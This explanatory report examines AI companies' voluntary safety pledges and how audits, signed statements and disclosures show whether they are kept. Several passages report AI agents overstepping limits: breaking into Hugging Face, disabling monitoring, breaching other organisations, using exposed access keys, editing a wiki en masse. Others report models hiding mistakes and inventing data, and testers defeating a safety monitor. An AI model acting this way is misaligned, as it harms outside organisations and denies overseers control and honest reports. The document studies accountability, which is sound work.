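# Proof that AI companies keep their safety pledges: what each kind shows and what it costs

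## Safety pledges and what counts as proof

A safety pledge is a public promise by an AI company about how it will build, test, secure or release its systems. Some pledges repeat what a law already requires, but most of the well-known ones are voluntary. Companies have promised to let outsiders test their models, to publish the results, to guard the models against theft and, in some cases, to hold back a system that turns out to be too dangerous. Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company kept its promise because the company holds the test logs, access records and internal messages that would settle the matter. Campaign groups, investors, customers and lawmakers therefore have to ask for proof, and some kinds of proof are much stronger than others.

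### The main pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to a list of voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Others signed later that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has eight items. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical files that make up a trained model, so that anyone who copies them has the model). Three more items commit them to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. The last two, on researching societal risks and using AI for goals such as fighting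 climate change, are so loose that it is hard to see how a company could break them. Researchers have since scored the signatories on the list, with very mixed results.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" models are the most capable of the day). Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework. Most of the specific promises are now in these frameworks, which each company writes and revises itself.

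The newest joint pledge dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a one-page document entitled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The title uses "Super Intelligence" because, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump ordered the government that same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported, so nobody can hold those companies to the accord.

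The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, keeps a copy of the accord, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes it layer by layer. Each signatory undertakes to have:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
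- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It creates no penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the text leaves open who qualifies as an independent assessor. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a stake in the answer, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord.

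On 3 December 2026 the signatories met the administration's task force and agreed on dates. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet. The meeting did not settle which "critical areas" the controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which cites the American outlet Semafor.

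### Four types of claim

People can check a pledge only one claim at a time, where a claim is a single statement in the pledge. Claims fall into four types, and each needs different evidence.

Some claims are about whether a company published what it promised. In the 2023 commitments, the companies promised "reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including the safety tests they ran and the limitations they found. An outsider can check from public documents whether a report exists, whether it appeared before the release, and whether it covers the promised topics. The arguments will be about qualifiers such as "within scope". The 2023 commitments about particular models apply only to models more powerful than the company's current best, so a company that releases a weaker model without a report has not broken its promise.

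A second type of pledge concerns procedure. The 2023 promise of red-teaming that draws on independent experts, for example, requires certain people to do certain work before a certain date. That work leaves evidence such as contracts, invoices and test logs, and the testers can say whether they were there and how long they had. The evidence is private, but someone with access can find it. The weakness is that a company can follow the procedure without testing thoroughly, for instance by giving two outside experts an afternoon each.

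Other claims describe a condition that can change. Under the 2023 commitments, companies limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose job requires it. This can become false when someone adds a contractor to the wrong group, so a checker has to look at a stated moment or sample across a stated period. A finding that access was properly limited on 1 March is weak evidence that it was in April.

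The last type is the claim that something never happened, such as the accord's promise that models do not hack or access outside systems in unintended ways. This type is the hardest to prove because no single document can confirm it, though one counterexample would refute it. The company can offer only an absence of recorded incidents. How much that absence shows depends on the company's monitoring, since a company that keeps no logs would also have no recorded incidents.

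A company can sincerely deny a safety failure because it hasn't discovered it yet. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. If someone had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its models had ever broken into another company's systems, a sincere "no" could have been false. The delay was longer at Anthropic, which disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's count of incidents is now also in dispute. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging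 Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Some negative claims are easier to check than others. To check the claim "We released no model without outside testing", a checker can ask for the test record of each public release, since these form a short list that anyone can compile. A claim that a model has never broken into a computer system is harder to check, because a break-in could have happened in any session in which the model had tools and a network connection.

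### Compliance and adequacy

A company complies with a pledge when it does what it promised. The pledge is adequate if keeping it makes the system safe enough. Evidence of compliance is often poor evidence of adequacy, and vice versa. For example, the accord's external auditor assesses whether controls are operating "as intended", which means as the company intended. If a company designs a monitor to read one session in a thousand and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the control operates as intended, whether or not that is enough monitoring to make the system safe.

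Checks on whether a company kept its pledges (compliance) are easily confused with checks on whether its safeguards work (adequacy), because the same outside groups do both. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for a check on compliance, by evaluators with "employee-like access" who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". OpenAI's later agreements with four outside evaluators lean toward testing adequacy. ITPro reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect this. Another, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. This work is useful, but good results would not show whether OpenAI had kept a particular promise.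 OpenAI nonetheless presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

It is easier to demand proof that a company kept its pledge (compliance) than proof that the pledge is enough to make its models safe (adequacy), because the text of the pledge sets the standard for compliance. There is no agreed standard for adequacy, as the companies acknowledged in 2023 when they signed a document that calls the evaluation of model safety "an open area of scientific inquiry". A company asked to prove that a model is safe will reply with a long argument, but one asked to prove that an outside group tested it before release can give the group's name and the date of the test. The risk is that checks on compliance will displace the question people care about, which is whether the models are safe. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology,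 told Rubio-Licht that without other tools, such as mandatory fixes and a clear allocation of responsibilities, evaluations could end up "as a checkbox exercise".

### Which text, on which date

Companies sometimes change the most important parts of their pledges. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, a full rewrite in effect since 24 February 2026, drops that pledge. It relies on safety roadmaps and on risk reports, which are periodic written arguments, with evidence, that the danger from the company's systems is acceptable. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

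If an auditor had found in March 2026 that Anthropic complied with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the finding could have been accurate. But the public would have learned nothing from it about the promise to slow down that many people remembered, because the company had dropped that promise. A company can also do more than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next flagship by at least six weeks while smaller-scale internal research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic chose this delay after dropping its promise to slow down, so the delay is not evidence that the old promise still holds.

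The accord's wording has already shifted. In the September text, models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the White House's December statement, as quoted by Reuters, the controls are to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The later version drops "hack", and "unexpected" is narrower than "unintended", because engineers may well expect a model to break out of a test without intending it to. The change could be loose drafting by a press office, but it could also become the standard the auditors use. Press accounts have added errors too. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that the models will not hack "in intended ways", which reverses the promise.

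Any proof must name the dated text that a company's conduct is being compared with, including the version number if there is one. Readers need to see that text to make the comparison themselves, and sometimes they cannot. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), for example, describes federal rules for frontier models that the government chose not to publish.

### Five kinds of proof, four questions

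Five kinds of proof come up again and again:

- In a self-attestation, the company itself states that it has kept the pledge, and nobody outside checks.
- In an officer's certificate, a named person in the company signs that statement and answers for it.
- In an audit, an outside body that sees non-public evidence checks the company's claims against stated criteria, at one of several levels of thoroughness.
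- In a filing, the company gives its statement or its documents to a regulator.
- A protected channel lets staff report a broken pledge to someone with power to act, with a remedy if the company punishes them for it.

Four questions apply to every kind of proof: who makes the claim, what they saw, what the public can read, and who bears the consequences if the claim is false.

The accord's promise of an outside auditor shows how to apply the questions. According to National Law Review, the accord names no auditors and sets no qualifications for them, so it is unclear who will do the audits. It also sets no testing method or access rules, which leaves open what the auditors will see. It does not require the companies to publish the reports, and it has no penalty for a false one. A company could fully comply with this part of the accord while the public learned only that an auditor exists.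 OpenAI has since gone further than the accord requires. It has named its four evaluators, promised that reports will follow, and described what the evaluators may use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers. These details answer, or begin to answer, the first three questions.

Published information deserves special suspicion because it can shrink without any announcement. The US government has a small centre for testing AI models, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking why in August. Readers outside government now learn nothing from whatever the centre still finds.

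### How much a piece of evidence should count

Evidence that a company kept a pledge is strong when it would be much more likely to appear if the company had kept the pledge than if it had broken it. Evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't help show whether the company kept the pledge, however official it looks. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

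In an example with invented numbers, 100 companies make the same safety pledge, and 60 keep it while 40 break it. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these companies should be 60% confident that it kept the pledge. Of the companies that kept it, 98% publicly state that they did. Of those that broke it, 80% state the same, because a false statement carries little penalty and some of the people writing it do not know the truth. That gives about 59 true statements and 32 false ones, so a reader who sees a company's statement should be about 65% confident, up from 60%.

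Suppose an auditor examines 100 companies, 60 of which kept their pledge. If 90% of those 60 get a clean report, and so do 20% of the 40 that broke it, then 54 of the 62 clean reports are correct. A clean report therefore raises confidence that a company kept its pledge from 60% to about 87%.

| Evidence | Chance if kept | Chance if broken | Ratio | Confidence, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
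| Company states that it kept the pledge | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 65% |
| Company declines to state it | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 13% |
| Company states it, and a lie would cost the signer dearly | 98% | 40% | 2.5 | 79% |
| Clean audit | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 87% |
| Audit that finds a breach | 10% | 80% | 0.1 | 16% |

The refusal row may be the most useful one to a campaigner. A company's statement is weak evidence that it keeps its pledge, but refusing to make one is strong evidence that it doesn't, provided nearly every honest company would make the statement. This is a decent reason to ask for statements even if one expects to believe few of them. Refusal is strong evidence only while it is rare among companies that keep their word, which would no longer be the case if lawyers advised every company to say nothing.

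The third row shows the effect of a penalty. The company reveals no more than before, but its claim to have kept the pledge is stronger evidence because fewer companies that broke the pledge risk making the same claim. Giving auditors better access strengthens an audit in a similar way, by reducing the 20% of broken pledges that they miss.

A reader who starts out giving the company only a 20% chance of having kept its word would move to about 23% on the statement and 53% on the clean audit. The ratios are the same for both readers, so they are more useful to argue about than trust in general. Readers can multiply the ratios for the two pieces of evidence only if the two are independent. If the auditor mostly read papers that the company had prepared, the company's mistakes and omissions carry over into the audit, and the statement adds almost nothing to it.

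The same arithmetic applies when a company offers an empty incident log as proof that something never happened. Suppose its monitoring has a 50% chance of catching a break-in by one of its models and never raises a false alarm. An empty log is certain if no break-in occurred and 50% likely if one did, so someone who was 60% confident that none occurred should become 75% confident. If the monitoring has a 90% chance of catching a break-in, that confidence should rise to 94%. With no monitoring it should stay at 60%, so anyone who receives an empty log should ask how likely the company was to notice a break-in.

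## What a company says about itself

A company can produce a self-attestation in an afternoon, and in the invented example above it raised a reader's confidence only from 60% to 65%. Real self-attestations range from one sentence by a spokesperson to a system card with dozens of test results. The long ones can be much stronger evidence, because they contain details that an outsider can check and sometimes facts that the company had reason to hide.

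### From the test logs to the published page

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model could remove the bottlenecks that limit large hacking operations. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI compiled an internal Safeguards Report on its defences against misuse, and its internal Safety Advisory Group relied on that report when it found the defences sufficient. The card, which is unsigned and uses "we" throughout, gives the public a summary. OpenAI itself ran most of the tests, judged the results and chose what outsiders would read.

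Two outside evaluators, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested near-final versions of the model, and the American and British government institutes had early access. The card gives OpenAI's summaries of their findings. These are still better evidence than an internal test, because a tester who felt misquoted could object in public, unless a contract forbids it.

OpenAI openly left some things out of the summary, such as details that could help attackers. Other gaps are easier to miss. Testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat one of the safeguards, an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. None of those hours were spent on GPT-5.3-Codex, because the testers used earlier models, the last of them GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that a newer model could change some results "but likely not significantly".

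Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the largest gap is in what they disclose about models they never release. OpenAI says an internal research model, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, was the main driver of the July attack on Hugging Face.

Outsiders can check some of the numbers in a system card but must take others on trust. CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications, is public, and OpenAI reported running 34 of its 40 challenges. Other researchers with access to the model could repeat that test. They could not repeat the test on OpenAI's in-house Cyber Range, where the pass rate rose from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders can also compare the card with the company's pledge, as critics of GPT-5.3-Codex did within days.

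Shorter statements give outsiders less to check. When those critics accused OpenAI of breaking a California law, SB 53, a spokesperson replied that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The reply doesn't specify a period, a version of the framework or anyone who checked. It has some value, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Questionnaire answers can be just as vague. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one company answers "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. A company that once read such a report could give the same answer as one that reviews them every week.

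A statement can also be wrong because nobody at the company checked it. In a multistate letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure or isolated. If a company's engineers believe that a test environment is sealed, the people who write its public documents will probably say that it is.

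### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to check companies against their own documents. It splits the eight commitments made in 2023 into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. For the red-teaming commitment, the questions are whether the company's own staff attack its models, whether outside experts do, and whether the work covers all the risks the commitment lists.

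The team scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, for 480 scores in total. A company got one point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. The team ignored press reports and leaks. Two researchers worked out each score separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the rest. The researchers blame many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

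OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the most recent company to sign, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53.3% and the median 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced models, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The averages for individual commitments differ even more.

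| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half of the companies make no such models and mostly scored full marks anyway |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 report what their models can do; five report safety evaluations |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their safety teams |
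| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share it with the government |
| Red-team the models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Use AI for society's great challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

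The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues give 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has 0% for weight security in the text and 100% in a table. Changing three of the 480 scores therefore moves the average for this commitment by about six points, though it is the lowest of the eight either way. The same three scores probably explain why the overall average is 52% in the abstract that the conference published and 53% elsewhere.

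A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and how much that matters depends on what the company had promised. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well may not disclose how it does so, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness here could weaken security, so silence is weak evidence that a company neglects its weights. The public-reporting commitment, however, did require publication. Only five companies had published safety evaluations for their flagship model, which is close to direct evidence that the others fell short, unless their models were outside the scope of the commitments.

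A score of one is also weak evidence, because it means only that the company's documents describe the practice. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company did other things that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies can also raise their scores by writing more. OpenAI missed the point for a programme to detect insider threats, but its GPT-5.3-Codex card of 2026 mentions "Insider-Risk programs", which might be enough to earn it. The programme may be new, or it may have already existed when OpenAI was scored.

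The study is most useful for comparing what companies say about the same promise. Wang and colleagues also found companies giving themselves too much credit. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material that anyone could read, and Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without saying that it covered AI systems. Neither company was given the point. Wang and colleagues cite as better practice a page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it believes fulfil them, but they stress that the page doesn't prove that Anthropic meets the standard.

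In 2026 the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, used its Watchtower dashboard to record changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The dashboard is better suited to catching a particular breach than to ranking companies, and it relies on the judgement of a group that is looking for breaches. Gallagher's piece on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 but that external assessments of compliance were still limited.

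### When the documents and the pledge disagree

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a safety report. A short model card (Google's name for a system card) followed about three weeks later. Google said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting them. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a model report, so the campaigners could not conclusively prove a breach by showing that the report was delayed, and no authority was responsible for deciding the matter.

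A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes that when the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. The inference is plausible, and Google could settle the matter by publishing the date and subject of the further evaluations.

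OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning protection against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, when the model reaches the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High and released it without these safeguards. OpenAI had already written in the model's system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

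Who was right depends partly on whether the framework, as it stood on the day of release, required the safeguards. OpenAI concedes in the note that the wording could give the impression that it did. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote in a post on X, quoted by Nolan, that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same view.

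The other question is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits in the card that it has no robust test for this and relies on substitutes. The model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one of Irregular's tests. But US government testers saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project has the stronger case on the text, but nobody outside OpenAI can settle whether the model had this autonomy.

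If OpenAI did break its framework, it would have violated SB 53, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI, which both wrote the framework and interpreted it in this case, said it would make its intended meaning explicit in later versions.

Critics raised the framework again after the Hugging Face attack. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. At that level, further development must wait for stronger safeguards. An incident can expose a doubtful classification, but only after the harm has happened.

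Companies have strong incentives to decide that a model falls below a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Even so, his account gives readers a reason to look hardest at statements that free a company from a burdensome duty.

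A numerical threshold leaves less room for such judgement calls. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Readers can disagree about that exception, but they can compare the score with the limit without access to xAI's internal information. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

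Even a precise statement of compliance means little unless the reader knows which document it refers to. OpenAI now has two, its own *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy California and European Union law. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for the California law. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy because it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. A company could break its voluntary policy and still truthfully say that it had followed its legal framework.

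### Why an admission counts for more

A company gains from saying it kept a pledge, whether or not it did, but usually loses by saying it broke one, so it has almost no reason to invent a lapse. American courts use a similar idea when they admit certain second-hand statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

The arithmetic of the last section shows why an admission is usually stronger evidence than a claim of success. In an invented example, 40 of 100 companies broke their pledge and 30% of those admit it, which gives 12 true admissions. If 1% of the 60 that kept it also report a breach, perhaps through confusion, that adds fewer than one false admission. An admission therefore raises a reader's confidence that the company broke its pledge from 40% to about 95%. The increase is this large because companies that broke the pledge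 are 30 times as likely to report a breach as companies that kept it. Few claims of success are that much more common in one group than in the other.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card has several admissions of this kind. OpenAI reports that its testers found six methods that defeated the monitor completely on a set of sample requests, and 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. It also reports that the British institute built a working attack against the monitor in only about ten hours. Readers can believe these figures more readily than OpenAI's conclusion in the card that the remaining risk is acceptable.

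An admission is evidence of the lapse it describes, but it doesn't show that there were no others, and a company can admit small faults to look candid about everything. An admission can also be used against the company. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI cites the company's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Campaigners who simply count published lapses will penalize companies for publishing them.

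The date of an admission also matters. Once outsiders have found the lapse, the admission loses most of its value as evidence, because the company can no longer deny the lapse and has little to lose by confirming it.

### When OpenAI told the public

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, searched public code for other people's access keys and invented earnings data, or uploaded files to public websites without asking. The earliest incident dates from October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports when OpenAI discovered several of them, so readers can calculate how long it took to disclose those incidents.

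| Incident | OpenAI discovered it | OpenAI told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 21 July | 1 day |
| Unreleased model wrote unrelated instructions into its own summaries | 9 August | 16 September | 38 days |
| Models in training wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes | 9 July | 16 September | 69 days |
| Model used an exposed access key and made up the data it could not find | 25 May | 16 September | 114 days |

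OpenAI was quickest to disclose an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, and slower to disclose events that few outsiders could have known about. Four cases are too few to prove that the company discloses faster when others already know about an event, and the Hugging Face attack was also by far the most serious, which may explain the speed.

In another case, OpenAI's agents made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. Four outside researchers, whom Gizmodo names as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, documented the activity and published their findings. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Reuters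 also reported that the company kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face.

OpenAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget prints in full. The company wrote that until 2026 it had treated misalignment mainly as a research question and reported it in publications such as system cards. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach and disclosed it the day after making the connection. It considered the wiki incident similar to behaviour it had already described publicly, and said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such incidents. This explanation has some merit, because the European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and as The Next Web points out, the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

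However, nobody could have learned from the earlier publications that OpenAI's agents had been rewriting this particular site. The lack of an industry standard did not prevent disclosure either, since OpenAI wrote its own standard within weeks of the criticism. Reuters' explanation and OpenAI's could both be true. OpenAI had no written rule at the time, so outsiders have nothing to compare its decision with.

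The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months late, as OpenAI did.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, take longer and have no fixed limit, and legal or security obligations can delay the details of any case. An employee who wants to disclose an incident and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. If OpenAI had published the access-key incident within 12 business days of discovering it, the public would have learned of it around 10 June instead of 16 September. But everyone who applies the procedure works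 for OpenAI, and readers can check whether it meets its targets only if it publishes the date it started counting.

### What makes a statement stronger

Like any other proof, a company's statement should cite the dated text it refers to, since "we complied with our framework" could mean either of OpenAI's documents. Wang and colleagues also recommend that each commitment state what evidence would be enough to show that a company has kept it.

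The statement should also include any exceptions, and the company should publish them before relying on them. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether an exception was invented to excuse what the company did. OpenAI's condition about long-range autonomy and Google's "experimental" label may both be defensible, but readers learned of OpenAI's condition on release day and of Google's label when they asked why there was no report.

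A named person should sign the statement. An unnamed spokesperson risks little by expressing confidence, and nobody outside the company can ask them what they checked. How much a signature adds depends on what the signer saw and what they would lose if the statement were false.

If a company sets a publication date in advance, missing it is evidence of a broken pledge. Without such a date, Google could say that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was pending. If it had promised a card on the day of any public release, experimental or not, anyone could have seen the next day that it had broken the promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company report what it has done about each part of a commitment six months after making it. Regular reporting dates also keep a company from waiting until it has good news to report.

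Finally, the company should promise to correct the statement in the same place, within a stated number of days of learning that it was wrong. Some statements made in good faith will turn out to be false, as with the test environment that was not isolated. The correction should leave the original wording visible and give the date the company found the error, so that readers can see how long the false statement stood.

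## Named compliance officers and signed certificates

Someone who signs a company's statement in their own name has a reason to ask the test team for its records before signing, because a regulator, court or reporter can later ask what they saw.

In the invented example above, a reader who had only a company's statement was 65% confident that it had kept its pledge, or 79% if the signer would be severely punished for lying. The threat of punishment adds little, however, if the signer is unlikely to find out about a breach. Suppose nobody knowingly signs a false certificate. If signers have an even chance of discovering a breach, half of the companies that broke their pledge will still issue a certificate that the signer wrongly believes is true, and a reader who started at 60% should be about 75% confident. If signers discover nine breaches in ten, the reader can be 94% confident.

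A company can also have a named officer who never signs anything in public. This is roughly the case at the large AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to publish signed certificates that they followed their safety frameworks.

### The officers in post

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023, in its first safety policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools.

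Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as rewritten in 2026, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. When staff have drafted a risk report, the chief executive and the officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether it is adequate and what to do with the models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same danger anyway.

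The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officer alone can stop a release. Its governance section also has no rule about who may remove the officer.

The officer interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes for the board to approve. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic 2026). The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the short interval led to rushed tests. That may be right, but the people responsible for meeting the deadline could also propose a later one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company can change the policy at any time, so the whole arrangement depends on trust.

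Kaplan also oversees the development of Anthropic's models with other senior technical staff, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). He is probably hard to mislead about what a model can do, but delaying a model would also mean delaying his own work.

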